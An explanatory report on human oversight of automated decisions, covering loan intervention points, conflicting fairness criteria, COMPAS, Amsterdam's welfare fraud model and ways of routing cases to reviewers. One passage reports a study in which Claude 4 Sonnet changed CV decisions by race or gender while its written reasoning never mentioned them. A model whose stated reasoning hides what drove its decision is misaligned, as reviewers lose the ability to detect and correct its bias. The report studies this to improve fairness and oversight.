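# Human Intervention Points in AI Systems: Fairness and Accountability Through Review, Interface Design and Explanation

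## Automated decisions and the points where people can step in

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an agency pays them a benefit, or an employer hires or dismisses them. Some of this software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Much of it now uses a model, a formula that a computer works out from records of past cases. Organisations adopt these systems because they are fast, cheap and consistent. But the systems also repeat their mistakes, which can affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

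Engineers can change a model until its outputs meet a measurable standard of fairness. Organisations can also build in intervention points, places in the process where a person has the information and the power to change, stop or reverse what the system does. Lawmakers usually call this human oversight. How much a person can add depends heavily on where in the process they intervene.

### One loan application, from data to effect

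The computer scientist Josh Kroll describes automation as moving a task from a person to a piece of technology in Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, and uses lending as an example.

A bank deciding whether to lend to an applicant knows how its past customers repaid and has to predict how this one will. A model finds patterns linking past customers' attributes, such as income and existing debts, to their repayment records. It then uses the applicant's attributes to calculate a score, in this case an estimated 12 percent chance of default. To turn the score into a decision, the bank sets a threshold and refuses applicants whose estimated chance of default is above it.

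The right threshold depends on the bank's goals. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank €600 and a default costs it €5,400. For an applicant with default probability p, the expected profit is 600(1 − p) − 5,400p, or 600 − 6,000p, which is zero at p = 0.10. A bank that cares only about profit refuses everyone above 10 percent, including this applicant, at 12 percent. A bank that also wants to widen access to credit might set the cut-off at 13 percent, make the loan and expect to lose €120 on it. The two banks use the same model and see the same score, but make different decisions. Kroll calls "the computer decided" a fallacy because people determine what the automation decides.

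Our applicant applies to the profit-only bank and is refused. The sale of a flat later falls through because the applicant doesn't have the money. Suppose also that the file mistakenly still lists a debt the applicant paid off two years ago. Without that debt, the score would have been 7 percent.

A person could step in at six places:

| Intervention point | What a person can do there | Who feels the change |
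|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and threshold | Choose what the model predicts, what the bank wants from lending and where the cut-off lies | Every applicant |
| Correcting the data | Delete the repaid debt and have the model score the file again | This applicant, and others if the same fault runs through their records |
| Approving the decision | Read the file beside the score and lend despite the recommendation | This applicant, before the refusal goes out |
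| Watching results over time | Compare refusals and defaults across groups and months, then change the model | Future applicants |
| Hearing an appeal | Take new evidence from the applicant and reverse the refusal | This applicant, after the refusal |
| Switching the system off | Suspend the model and return to manual lending | Every applicant until the bank restarts it |

Someone who reviews single cases can do little about a badly chosen goal. Kroll gives the example of Stanford's hospital system, which used a points formula to ration its first COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021. The formula gave much more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of catching the virus, so it favoured senior staff over the younger doctors and nurses on the wards. Only five of the hospital's 1,300 residents (doctors in training) got a place in the first group. After complaints, the team in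 charge reviewed the list and added two more residents, while hundreds of senior staff who were working from home kept their places. The team stepped in at the wrong point, because the problem was in the formula's weights.

The person must also have real power to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sets out four conditions for effective oversight in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues. The system must offer a means of intervening, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, be free in practice to override the output, and intend to reduce the risks to the people concerned. A loan officer who sees "refuse, 12 percent" on the screen but has no file lacks the relevant information. An officer who can open the file but expects a reprimand for every override is not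 free in practice to disagree with the system.

### Fairness, transparency and accountability

People often ask for these three things in one breath, and a bank can supply any one of them without the others.

Fairness concerns how decisions and their errors affect different people. In *Better together?*, the legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) distinguish individual fairness, under which people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, from group fairness, under which groups such as men and women receive proportionally similar outcomes. Researchers turn such ideas into measurable conditions called fairness criteria, such as equal selection rates. Applying one rule to everybody does not ensure group fairness. Kroll points out that even then, applicants who do not resemble the bank's earlier successful customers get lower scores or no score at all.

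Transparency means that people can find out how a decision was made. This includes knowing what rules the bank uses and how it applied them in a given case. The published scoring formula would not help our applicant much, but a statement that the bank had counted an outstanding debt, with the lender's name, would expose the mistake at once.

Accountability is the hardest of the three to define because people use the word as general praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call them to account. The mechanism is more useful here because an outsider can check whether it exists. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes it as an arrangement in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum,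 which is a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences.

In the loan case, the actor is the bank or the manager who approved the model. The forum could be a court, a financial regulator or an ombudsman. Bovens defines consequences broadly enough to include bad publicity and the redress an ombudsman can secure without the power to impose fines. He considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none follow, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. Some scholars disagree and consider reporting, justification and debate sufficient. Bovens's stricter version seems the better test for a refused applicant, because a bank that explains its decision but risks nothing has little reason to look at the file again.

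A system can be transparent, fair or accountable without being all three. A bank might publish a rule that it refuses everyone from certain postal districts, which is transparent but unfair. Another bank's model might spread its refusals and errors evenly across groups while the bank keeps its workings secret, so our applicant never learns about the phantom debt. A third might publish its formula and its results by group in a country where no court or regulator will hear a complaint. Bovens insists that openness can give a forum the information it needs but does not create the forum. Accountability does not guarantee fairness either, because it works after the fact. A regulator may question a bank and fine it heavily while the people it wrongly refused remain without their loans.

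### Deciding, advising and the two kinds of loop

In a fully automated system, the bank's software compares the score with the threshold and sends the refusal itself. In an advisory system, the software shows the score, perhaps with a recommendation, and a loan officer decides. But if the officer accepts every recommendation because the software produced it, the review delays the decision without changing it. The EDPS cites Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using a tool to classify people as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Where reviewers rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and to safeguard it accordingly.

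Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. Such a high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers have stopped thinking, because careful officers working with an accurate tool might agree with it just as often. To tell whether the officers were using their own judgment, one would have to know what they did when the tool was wrong.

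A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must act on every case before the decision takes effect, as when a loan officer signs each refusal. It has a "human on the loop" if it acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in, as when a supervisor watches the daily refusal rate and can halt the software. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list both, along with "human in command", which usually means authority over whether and when to use the system. A system can also make decisions with no person involved, as Uber's did when it deactivated drivers' accounts automatically. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for this practice, and the fine is under appeal.

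Writers use these phrases differently. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* notes that in machine learning, "human in the loop" typically covers people who label or review data during a model's training or evaluation, and who may never see a live case. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* applies the phrase to the European right to obtain human intervention, which can mean a review after the decision. So when an organisation advertises a human in the loop, readers can't tell from the phrase alone when that person acts.

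The timing of a review matters to the applicant. An officer who spots the repaid debt before the refusal goes out can correct the decision in minutes. If an appeal panel spots it three months later, the bank can still lend the money, but the seller of the flat may have found another buyer. The EDPS therefore considers review most consequential when it happens before an output takes effect. It accepts that organisations with very large caseloads may have to review a sample of decisions afterwards, but warns that people outside the sample can suffer errors that nobody looks for.

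Later review can reveal patterns that an officer with a single file cannot see. Someone who studies ten thousand decisions can see that one group's applications are rejected twice as often as another's. However, the bank learns which borrowers defaulted but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its records contain much less evidence of wrongful refusals than of bad loans.

### Three claims for human intervention

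Corrêa and colleagues find three arguments in the literature for involving a person in automated decisions. The first is that a person can correct the system's bias and errors. The second is that a person can be held responsible, whereas an AI system cannot be liable because it has no legal personality. The third is that a person can bring empathy and an understanding of context, and so treat the applicant as an individual. Corrêa and colleagues count all three as ways to achieve fairness, using the word more broadly than a statistician would.

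*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged them with fraud and, if they did not answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44 percent were wrong. That is still a very bad error rate, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest in other ways.

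A person and a model working together form a new system with faults of its own, so someone has to test them together. Showing separately that people are good at context and machines at consistency would not help. Crootof and colleagues call reasoning from such separate strengths the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

The claim about responsibility requires evidence other than lower error rates. One would need to check whether a forum can question the bank and whether the person who answers had any real control over the result, because organisations can name a responsible employee who had no control.

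Respect for the affected person is even harder to measure. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong version of the argument, in which the mere presence of a human decision-maker makes a decision more humane. On that view, a reviewer could be worth having without improving any outcome. They also describe a weaker version, in which the human has to do something for the person, such as hear an objection or take account of an unusual circumstance. This version is easier to test, because a researcher can check whether the applicant got a hearing and whether anything said there could have changed the decision.

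The aims can also conflict. An officer who makes an exception for a recently bereaved applicant shows empathy, but also treats that applicant differently from others with the same score. Kroll observes that bankers' discretion has often favoured well-connected existing customers, so discretion granted for the sake of compassion may bring back the bias that the model was supposed to remove. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play, some unrelated to accuracy, such as slowing a process down or preserving a job. They argue that nobody can judge whether the human is succeeding until someone has specified which role the human should fill.

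## What fairness methods inside the model can and cannot settle

If a bank finds that its model rejects one group of applicants far more often than another, it can act before any loan officer sees a file. Its engineers can change the model's training data, its training objective, or the thresholds that turn its scores into decisions. Each method needs a fairness criterion, and choosing one is often harder than the engineering.

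### Changing the data, the objective or the thresholds

A model learns any link between group and outcome in its training records. Reweighting weakens that link before training starts. Suppose a bank has records on 100 past borrowers from each of two groups, and 60 defaulted in the first group and 40 in the second. The engineer counts each default in the first group as 0.83 of a case and each default in the second as 1.25. Repaid loans get the opposite weights, 1.25 in the first group and 0.83 in the second. Both groups then have a default rate of 50 percent in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to treat group membership, or a postcode that stands in for it, as a warning sign. But the weighted records no longer match the borrowers who actually apply.

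Training is normally a search for the settings that make prediction error as small as possible. To change the objective, the engineer adds a penalty for inequality, so that the computer minimises

prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups)

where λ (lambda) is a number the engineer picks. At zero the model ignores the gap. The larger λ is, the more accuracy the bank gives up to narrow it. The mathematics does not supply the right value.

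A bank can change the thresholds without changing the model. The profit-only bank described earlier could keep its 10 percent cut-off for one group and use 13 percent for the other, accepting an expected loss of €180 on a loan at 13 percent. This also works on a model the bank bought. But the bank has to know each applicant's group and treat people differently because of it, which is much of what anti-discrimination law tries to prevent.

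### Why the criteria conflict

Write Y = 1 for a person who would default, Ŷ = 1 for a person the model flags as too risky, and A for the person's group. Three common criteria for groups a and b are:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The model flags the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1. People who would repay face the same risk of a wrong flag in both groups, and people who would default are equally likely to slip through.
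- Equal predictive value: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b). A flag is right equally often in both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the last two generally cannot both hold when the groups differ in their base rate p, the share of people who would default. Her proof also uses the false positive rate (FPR), the share of borrowers who would repay but are flagged by the model; the false negative rate (FNR), the share of defaulters the model misses; and the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged borrowers who would default.

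Take a group of N people. The model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) defaulters and wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR good borrowers. Since PPV is the share of flags that are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Therefore (1 − p) × FPR = p(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV, and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The false positive rates must then be 1 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.47 and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.20. If each group has 1,000 people, the model correctly flags 350 of the 500 defaulters in the first group and wrongly flags about 233 of the 500 good borrowers. In the second, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 defaulters and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 good borrowers. In both groups 60% of the people flagged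 are defaulters, but a good borrower in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

The bank could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.20 and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the identity implies that the group's FNR would then rise to 0.7. The model would miss 350 of the group's 500 defaulters. The original example also fails demographic parity, because the share of a group that the model flags, p(1 − FNR)/PPV, is 58 percent in the first group and 35 percent in the second.

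All three criteria can hold at once if the base rates are equal. The conflict between equalised odds and equal predictive value also disappears if the model never flags a good borrower, because PPV is then 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups. Even a perfect model would break demographic parity when base rates differ, since it would flag exactly the people who default.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County and confirmed both findings. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent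 for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive value had to produce unequal error rates. But this reasoning takes the recorded rates as given, and part of the difference between them comes from policing if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct.

Choosing between the criteria requires a value judgement about which mistakes matter most. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares two settings. When software screens CVs, a wrong rejection ends a candidate's chances, while a wrong acceptance means a little extra interviewing for the employer. In criminal justice, a wrong high-risk rating can keep a person locked up, so one might care most about equalising the rate of that error across groups. Someone who puts public safety first could disagree, and no formula would settle the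 disagreement.

### The case for technical methods

Technical methods can still be worth having if the alternative is worse, and that is usually a person whose reasons nobody can inspect. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that discrimination is easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager accused of bias may lie, or may not know why one CV appealed more than another. With a model, an investigator can change one feature of an application, run it again and see whether the result changes. They can also find out what the model was trained to predict and on which records.

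This requires someone to have kept the records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make organisations store every component, including the training data, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Reading the code is not enough, because one has to run a model to learn what it does.

They trace most of the danger to choices people make before training. A police force that trains a hiring model to predict arrests will recruit officers who are good at making arrests, and may pass over those who are good at getting on with the neighbourhood. If an employer records which school applicants attended but not how well they did there, strong pupils from poor schools are hard to identify. Removing race from the data does not solve this, since a model can use correlated information instead. Sometimes a model needs data on race to be fair. If teachers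 write weaker references for pupils of one race, only a model with that data can learn that those pupils do better at college than their references suggest.

The evidence that prediction could help disadvantaged groups comes largely from a study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). It compared judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial, including in New York, with those of an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk. In simulations, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The researchers concluded that judges were treating noise as signal. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten of the jail's inmates, so they would have gained most from fewer detentions. However, these gains are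 simulated. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it, and the simulation left out the judges who would have to act on the scores.

Other work suggests that a model can sometimes be made fairer without becoming less accurate. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, start from "model multiplicity", the finding that many different models usually predict an outcome about equally well. Two models can each be right about 80 percent of applicants but wrong about different people, and one may spread its refusals far more evenly across groups. Developers already train many candidates to find the most accurate one. Black and colleagues propose that developers vary the features, the treatment of missing data and the training settings more widely, record each candidate's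 gap in selection rates alongside its accuracy, and choose the least discriminatory of the models that perform about equally well.

An independent monitor searched for alternatives to the models of Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to judge loan applicants, and found some with smaller disparities and comparable performance. The search covered only part of the development process, which suggests that some improvements were easy to find. Such searches will not always go so well. A model that makes few errors has few to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which changes will help most, and every extra model costs money. A firm could also keep searching indefinitely. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the decision to quit as an optimal stopping problem, in which the firm keeps training models as long as it expects the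 next one to reduce disparity by at least a certain amount, which someone still has to choose.

In American law, the question matters because a business can be liable for a practice that harms a protected group more than others, even unintentionally, if an equally effective and less harmful practice was available. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a range of federal and state regulators had by then instructed firms to look for such alternatives. The search narrows the gap in selection rates, but Chouldechova's identity still applies. Where base rates differ, gaps in error rates or predictive value will remain, and people can object to those.

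Some employers now screen CVs with large language models. They normally buy these models ready-made and cannot retrain them, so the obvious remedy for bias is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four versions of that instruction on CVs that were identical except for names suggesting a Black or white, male or female candidate. The instructions worked in a simple test, but when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Asking the models to reason step by step removed the bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent.

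Karvonen and Marks then edited the models themselves. As a language model reads a CV, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the model on synthetic texts about people of two groups and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u along which the model encodes race or gender. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model was processing a real CV, they replaced every activation v with

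v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. The edit moves every candidate to the same neutral midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation as it was.

Editing the four open models reduced their bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when a CV signalled race through an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, rather than through a name. Removing names would not have hidden that signal. After the edit, scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not edited, gave 63 CVs a different decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so someone reading it would have had no reason to object.

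This is strong evidence for a technical fix that a reviewer could hardly supply. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, mostly without detailed job descriptions. The design also avoids the conflict between fairness criteria, because the paired CVs are identical and the two groups are therefore equally qualified. In a real pool of applicants, unequal schooling or work experience would bring that conflict back. The study did not test whether the candidates the models picked would do the job well.

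### Fairness outside the model

Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as a court or a labour market, and that researchers make an "abstraction error" when they attribute it to the software alone. They describe five traps that follow from this error, and the bail courts illustrate most of them.

The framing trap is modelling only part of the system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Suppose a risk tool recommends jailing 30 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants, which satisfies demographic parity. The judge then releases half of the white defendants the tool flagged but only a quarter of the Black ones, so the court jails 15 percent of white defendants and 22.5 percent of Black defendants. The tool's guarantee covers its recommendations, not the judge's decisions. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category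 Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) mentions a real case from Kentucky, where white defendants gained more from a risk tool because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than urban judges did.

The portability trap is reusing a method in a new setting where its assumptions fail, as when a court adopts a tool that another jurisdiction tuned to its own concerns. The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context, and which people can legitimately continue to dispute. For example, a measure of outcomes cannot distinguish firing someone for her race, which is illegal, from firing her for theft, which may be legal.

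A new tool can also change the people and institutions around it, and Selbst and colleagues call the failure to account for this the ripple effect trap. Courts punish for several reasons, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only dangerousness. Judges who see the score every day may come to give dangerousness more weight. Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology.

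Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, goes further. He thinks the debate over whether algorithms can be fair applies the idea of fairness to the wrong kind of thing. He would instead study the "algorithmic bureaucracy", meaning the whole organisation that makes the decisions, including its staff, rules and software. In his view, fairness criteria can alert people to a possible problem in that larger system, but engineers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

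His best example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers check whether the products can predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could give every group the same average score and still be useless for predicting job performance. A fairness criterion applied to one tool at a time also doesn't measure who has to go through this kind of screening, mostly applicants for low-paid work in shops and call centres.

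Narayanan does not dismiss the technical work, and he credits public pressure over bias with some corrections, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV screener that disadvantaged women. But he argues that many harms had other causes, including the lack of an appeals process, which organisations resist providing because it takes staff time. He accepts the bail study's comparison between judges and the algorithm but objects that it leaves open how much risk justifies jailing anyone. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to warrant it.

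*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* also places the main danger in the choices of the people who build the system. It argues that algorithms help by forcing an organisation to put its goals in writing, because outsiders can then challenge them. Narayanan doubts that organisations can do this well, because officials typically discover what they value by comparing concrete policies. If they have to state an objective in advance, the decision may pass to engineers who have no authority to make it. Amsterdam tried to state its goals openly, test for bias and listen to critics. Which view is more convincing depends on whether that approach produces a fair system.

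### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to select which welfare applications to investigate for fraud. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, left out gender, nationality and age, and consulted outside experts. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which the city also consulted, persuaded it to drop some variables and then called for an end to the experiment. The council thought it disproportionate to score every applicant when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

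The city gave journalists the code and ran their tests on data it could not legally hand over. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
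| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people who did not warrant investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures. It disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second, because flags against them were more often wrong. The figures imply base rates of about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the others, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. The labels in the training data came from past investigations by city staff, so the base rates may reflect those employees' prejudices.

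Amsterdam chose to equalise the third measure, reasoning that each group should carry the same burden of wrongful investigations. The choice was defensible but debatable, because with those base rates, a model that wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group would still flag 28 percent of the Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation and 37 percent of the non-Dutch ones.

When the city ran the model on a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data, much as in the bank example above. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had warranted investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost eliminated the gap. In the city's internal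 tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than the city's caseworkers.

As a side effect, the correction substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else in false positive rates. Lighthouse Reports calls the first trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong. Chouldechova's identity rules out closing every gap while base rates differ, but a badly built model can sometimes be improved on two measures at once.

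In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

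Part of this failure was an ordinary engineering problem. More than half of the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging about 7 percent of the people on benefits. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many files, and a higher threshold could have reduced the flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, since there were fairly few wrong flags in each group among the 1,600 applications. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, and the evidence does not show that he would have failed.

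The case supports the technical camp in one important respect. The city measured its caseworkers by the same standard as the model and found that they were biased too, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. It might never have checked this without the project. When the city stopped the pilot, those caseworkers went back to doing the first screening, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

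The critics were right that equal numbers on past data did not guarantee equal treatment of live applicants, and no pilot result could have answered the council's objection to scoring everyone. Fairness researcher Hilde Weerts, interviewed in the Dutch university magazine Cursor for *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

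Amsterdam combined the model with human review. *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes a process in which one employee would check whether a flagged file deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Any of them might have caught a mistake about one applicant, but the city discovered the bias against women only when it compared results across the whole pilot.

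## Where review is placed and which cases reach a person

As in Amsterdam, the mistakes people can find depend on where they look. Few organisations have enough staff to look everywhere, so they must choose where to put reviewers. Suppose the bank from the earlier example decides 10,000 loan applications a week and refuses 3,000. It has five main options, which it can combine.

| Placement | What it can correct | What it misses |
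|---|---|---|
| Approving every case | Any mistake visible in a single file, before the decision takes effect | Patterns across files, and mistakes that hurried reviewers overlook |
| Reviewing exceptions | Mistakes in cases that the software marks as uncertain or unusual | Mistakes the model makes with high confidence |
| Reviewing adverse decisions only | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals |
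| Random sampling | Faults common enough to turn up in a sample | Most individual mistakes, and rare faults |
| Monitoring totals | Gaps between groups and sudden changes over time | Mistakes about one person |

The applicant with the phantom debt scored 12 percent, just above the bank's 10 percent cut-off, so a review of borderline cases would probably have included the file. If a larger false debt had pushed the score to 60 percent, the software would have refused the loan without review. A model calculates its confidence from the file it receives, so a wrong entry may not lower it. A review of all refusals would have included the file in both cases.

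Reviewing refusals also gives the bank evidence it otherwise lacks. When a reviewer overturns a refusal, the bank makes the loan and can see whether the customer repays. But reviewers who see only refusals can't notice if the model is too lenient with one group.

A random sample represents all decisions, including those the model made with high confidence. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a weekly sample of 200 will contain four mistakes on average. But a rare fault that affects one decision in 1,000 will be missing from about 82 percent of these samples, because 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

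### What the reviewer can do about a case

Two reviewers who see the same files may have very different powers. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify these arrangements using the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can stop, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results. Counting the real queries gives three types:

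- Trivial monitoring has none. The person can let the program finish or stop it, but can't change its output.
- Endpoint action has exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- Involved interaction has more than one, possibly with no limit set in advance. The person and the program take turns.

A loan officer who can only hold back a refusal letter is a trivial monitor, even if the bank requires a signature on every case. An officer who can turn the refusal into a loan performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the software might prompt the officer to confirm each listed debt before it calculates a score, which would reveal the phantom debt. The mathematics does not account for human limits. In theory, a single choice at the end could replace twenty yes-or-no questions, but the person would have to choose from more than a million options.

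Each type is prone to different failures. A person who can only stop the system has little to do for long periods, and may get tired, trust it too much or lack the courage to halt it. Endpoint action depends on a single decision, which a confusing screen or a late notification can spoil and which nobody checks afterwards. Involved interaction gives the person the most power but is the most complicated. Biases can build up over a long exchange, and the person may answer many small questions but still have very little influence. Chiodo and colleagues sort the causes of failure into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. They drew up the list from consultations with start-ups and earlier research, so it covers what can go wrong but not how often.

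Several of these failures coincided in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying them, because nobody had programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time, so nobody could have acted on the warning in time. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian earlier, but the employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone.

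Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where the law requires meaningful oversight, because each question reveals something about what the software is doing at that stage. But the longer the exchange, the harder it is to tell which answer led to a bad result. With endpoint action, it is clear who approved the output but not how the software arrived at it. They argue that this trade-off between explaining a system and attributing responsibility is unavoidable, based on the structure of the arrangements rather than an experiment. A bank could reduce the trade-off by logging every answer and rerunning the software with one answer changed. However, the software might then ask different questions, and nobody would know how the officer would have answered them.

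### Deferring when the model is unsure

To review exceptions, an organisation needs a rule for picking them. The simplest is the reject option, which goes back to the 1950s. The model decides a case only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise defers it to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explain how the threshold follows from the cost of deferral. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a deferral cost a fixed amount c. If the model's confidence in its answer is q, its expected loss from answering is 1 − q. Deferral is cheaper when

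c < 1 − q, which means q < 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the model defers every case in which its confidence is below 80 percent.

This version treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which doesn't suit the bank. An applicant with a 12 percent chance of default is 88 percent likely to repay, which is certain enough under this rule for the model to decide, even though the decision is a close one for the bank. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a variant with two thresholds on the score. The bank could lend automatically below 7 percent, refuse automatically above 14 percent and send everyone in between to a loan officer.

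Neither version considers how good the reviewer is. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and therefore passes these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Their alternative, learning to defer, compares the two for each case x:

defer if review cost(x) + person's expected loss(x) < model's expected loss(x)

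The reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is always the same.

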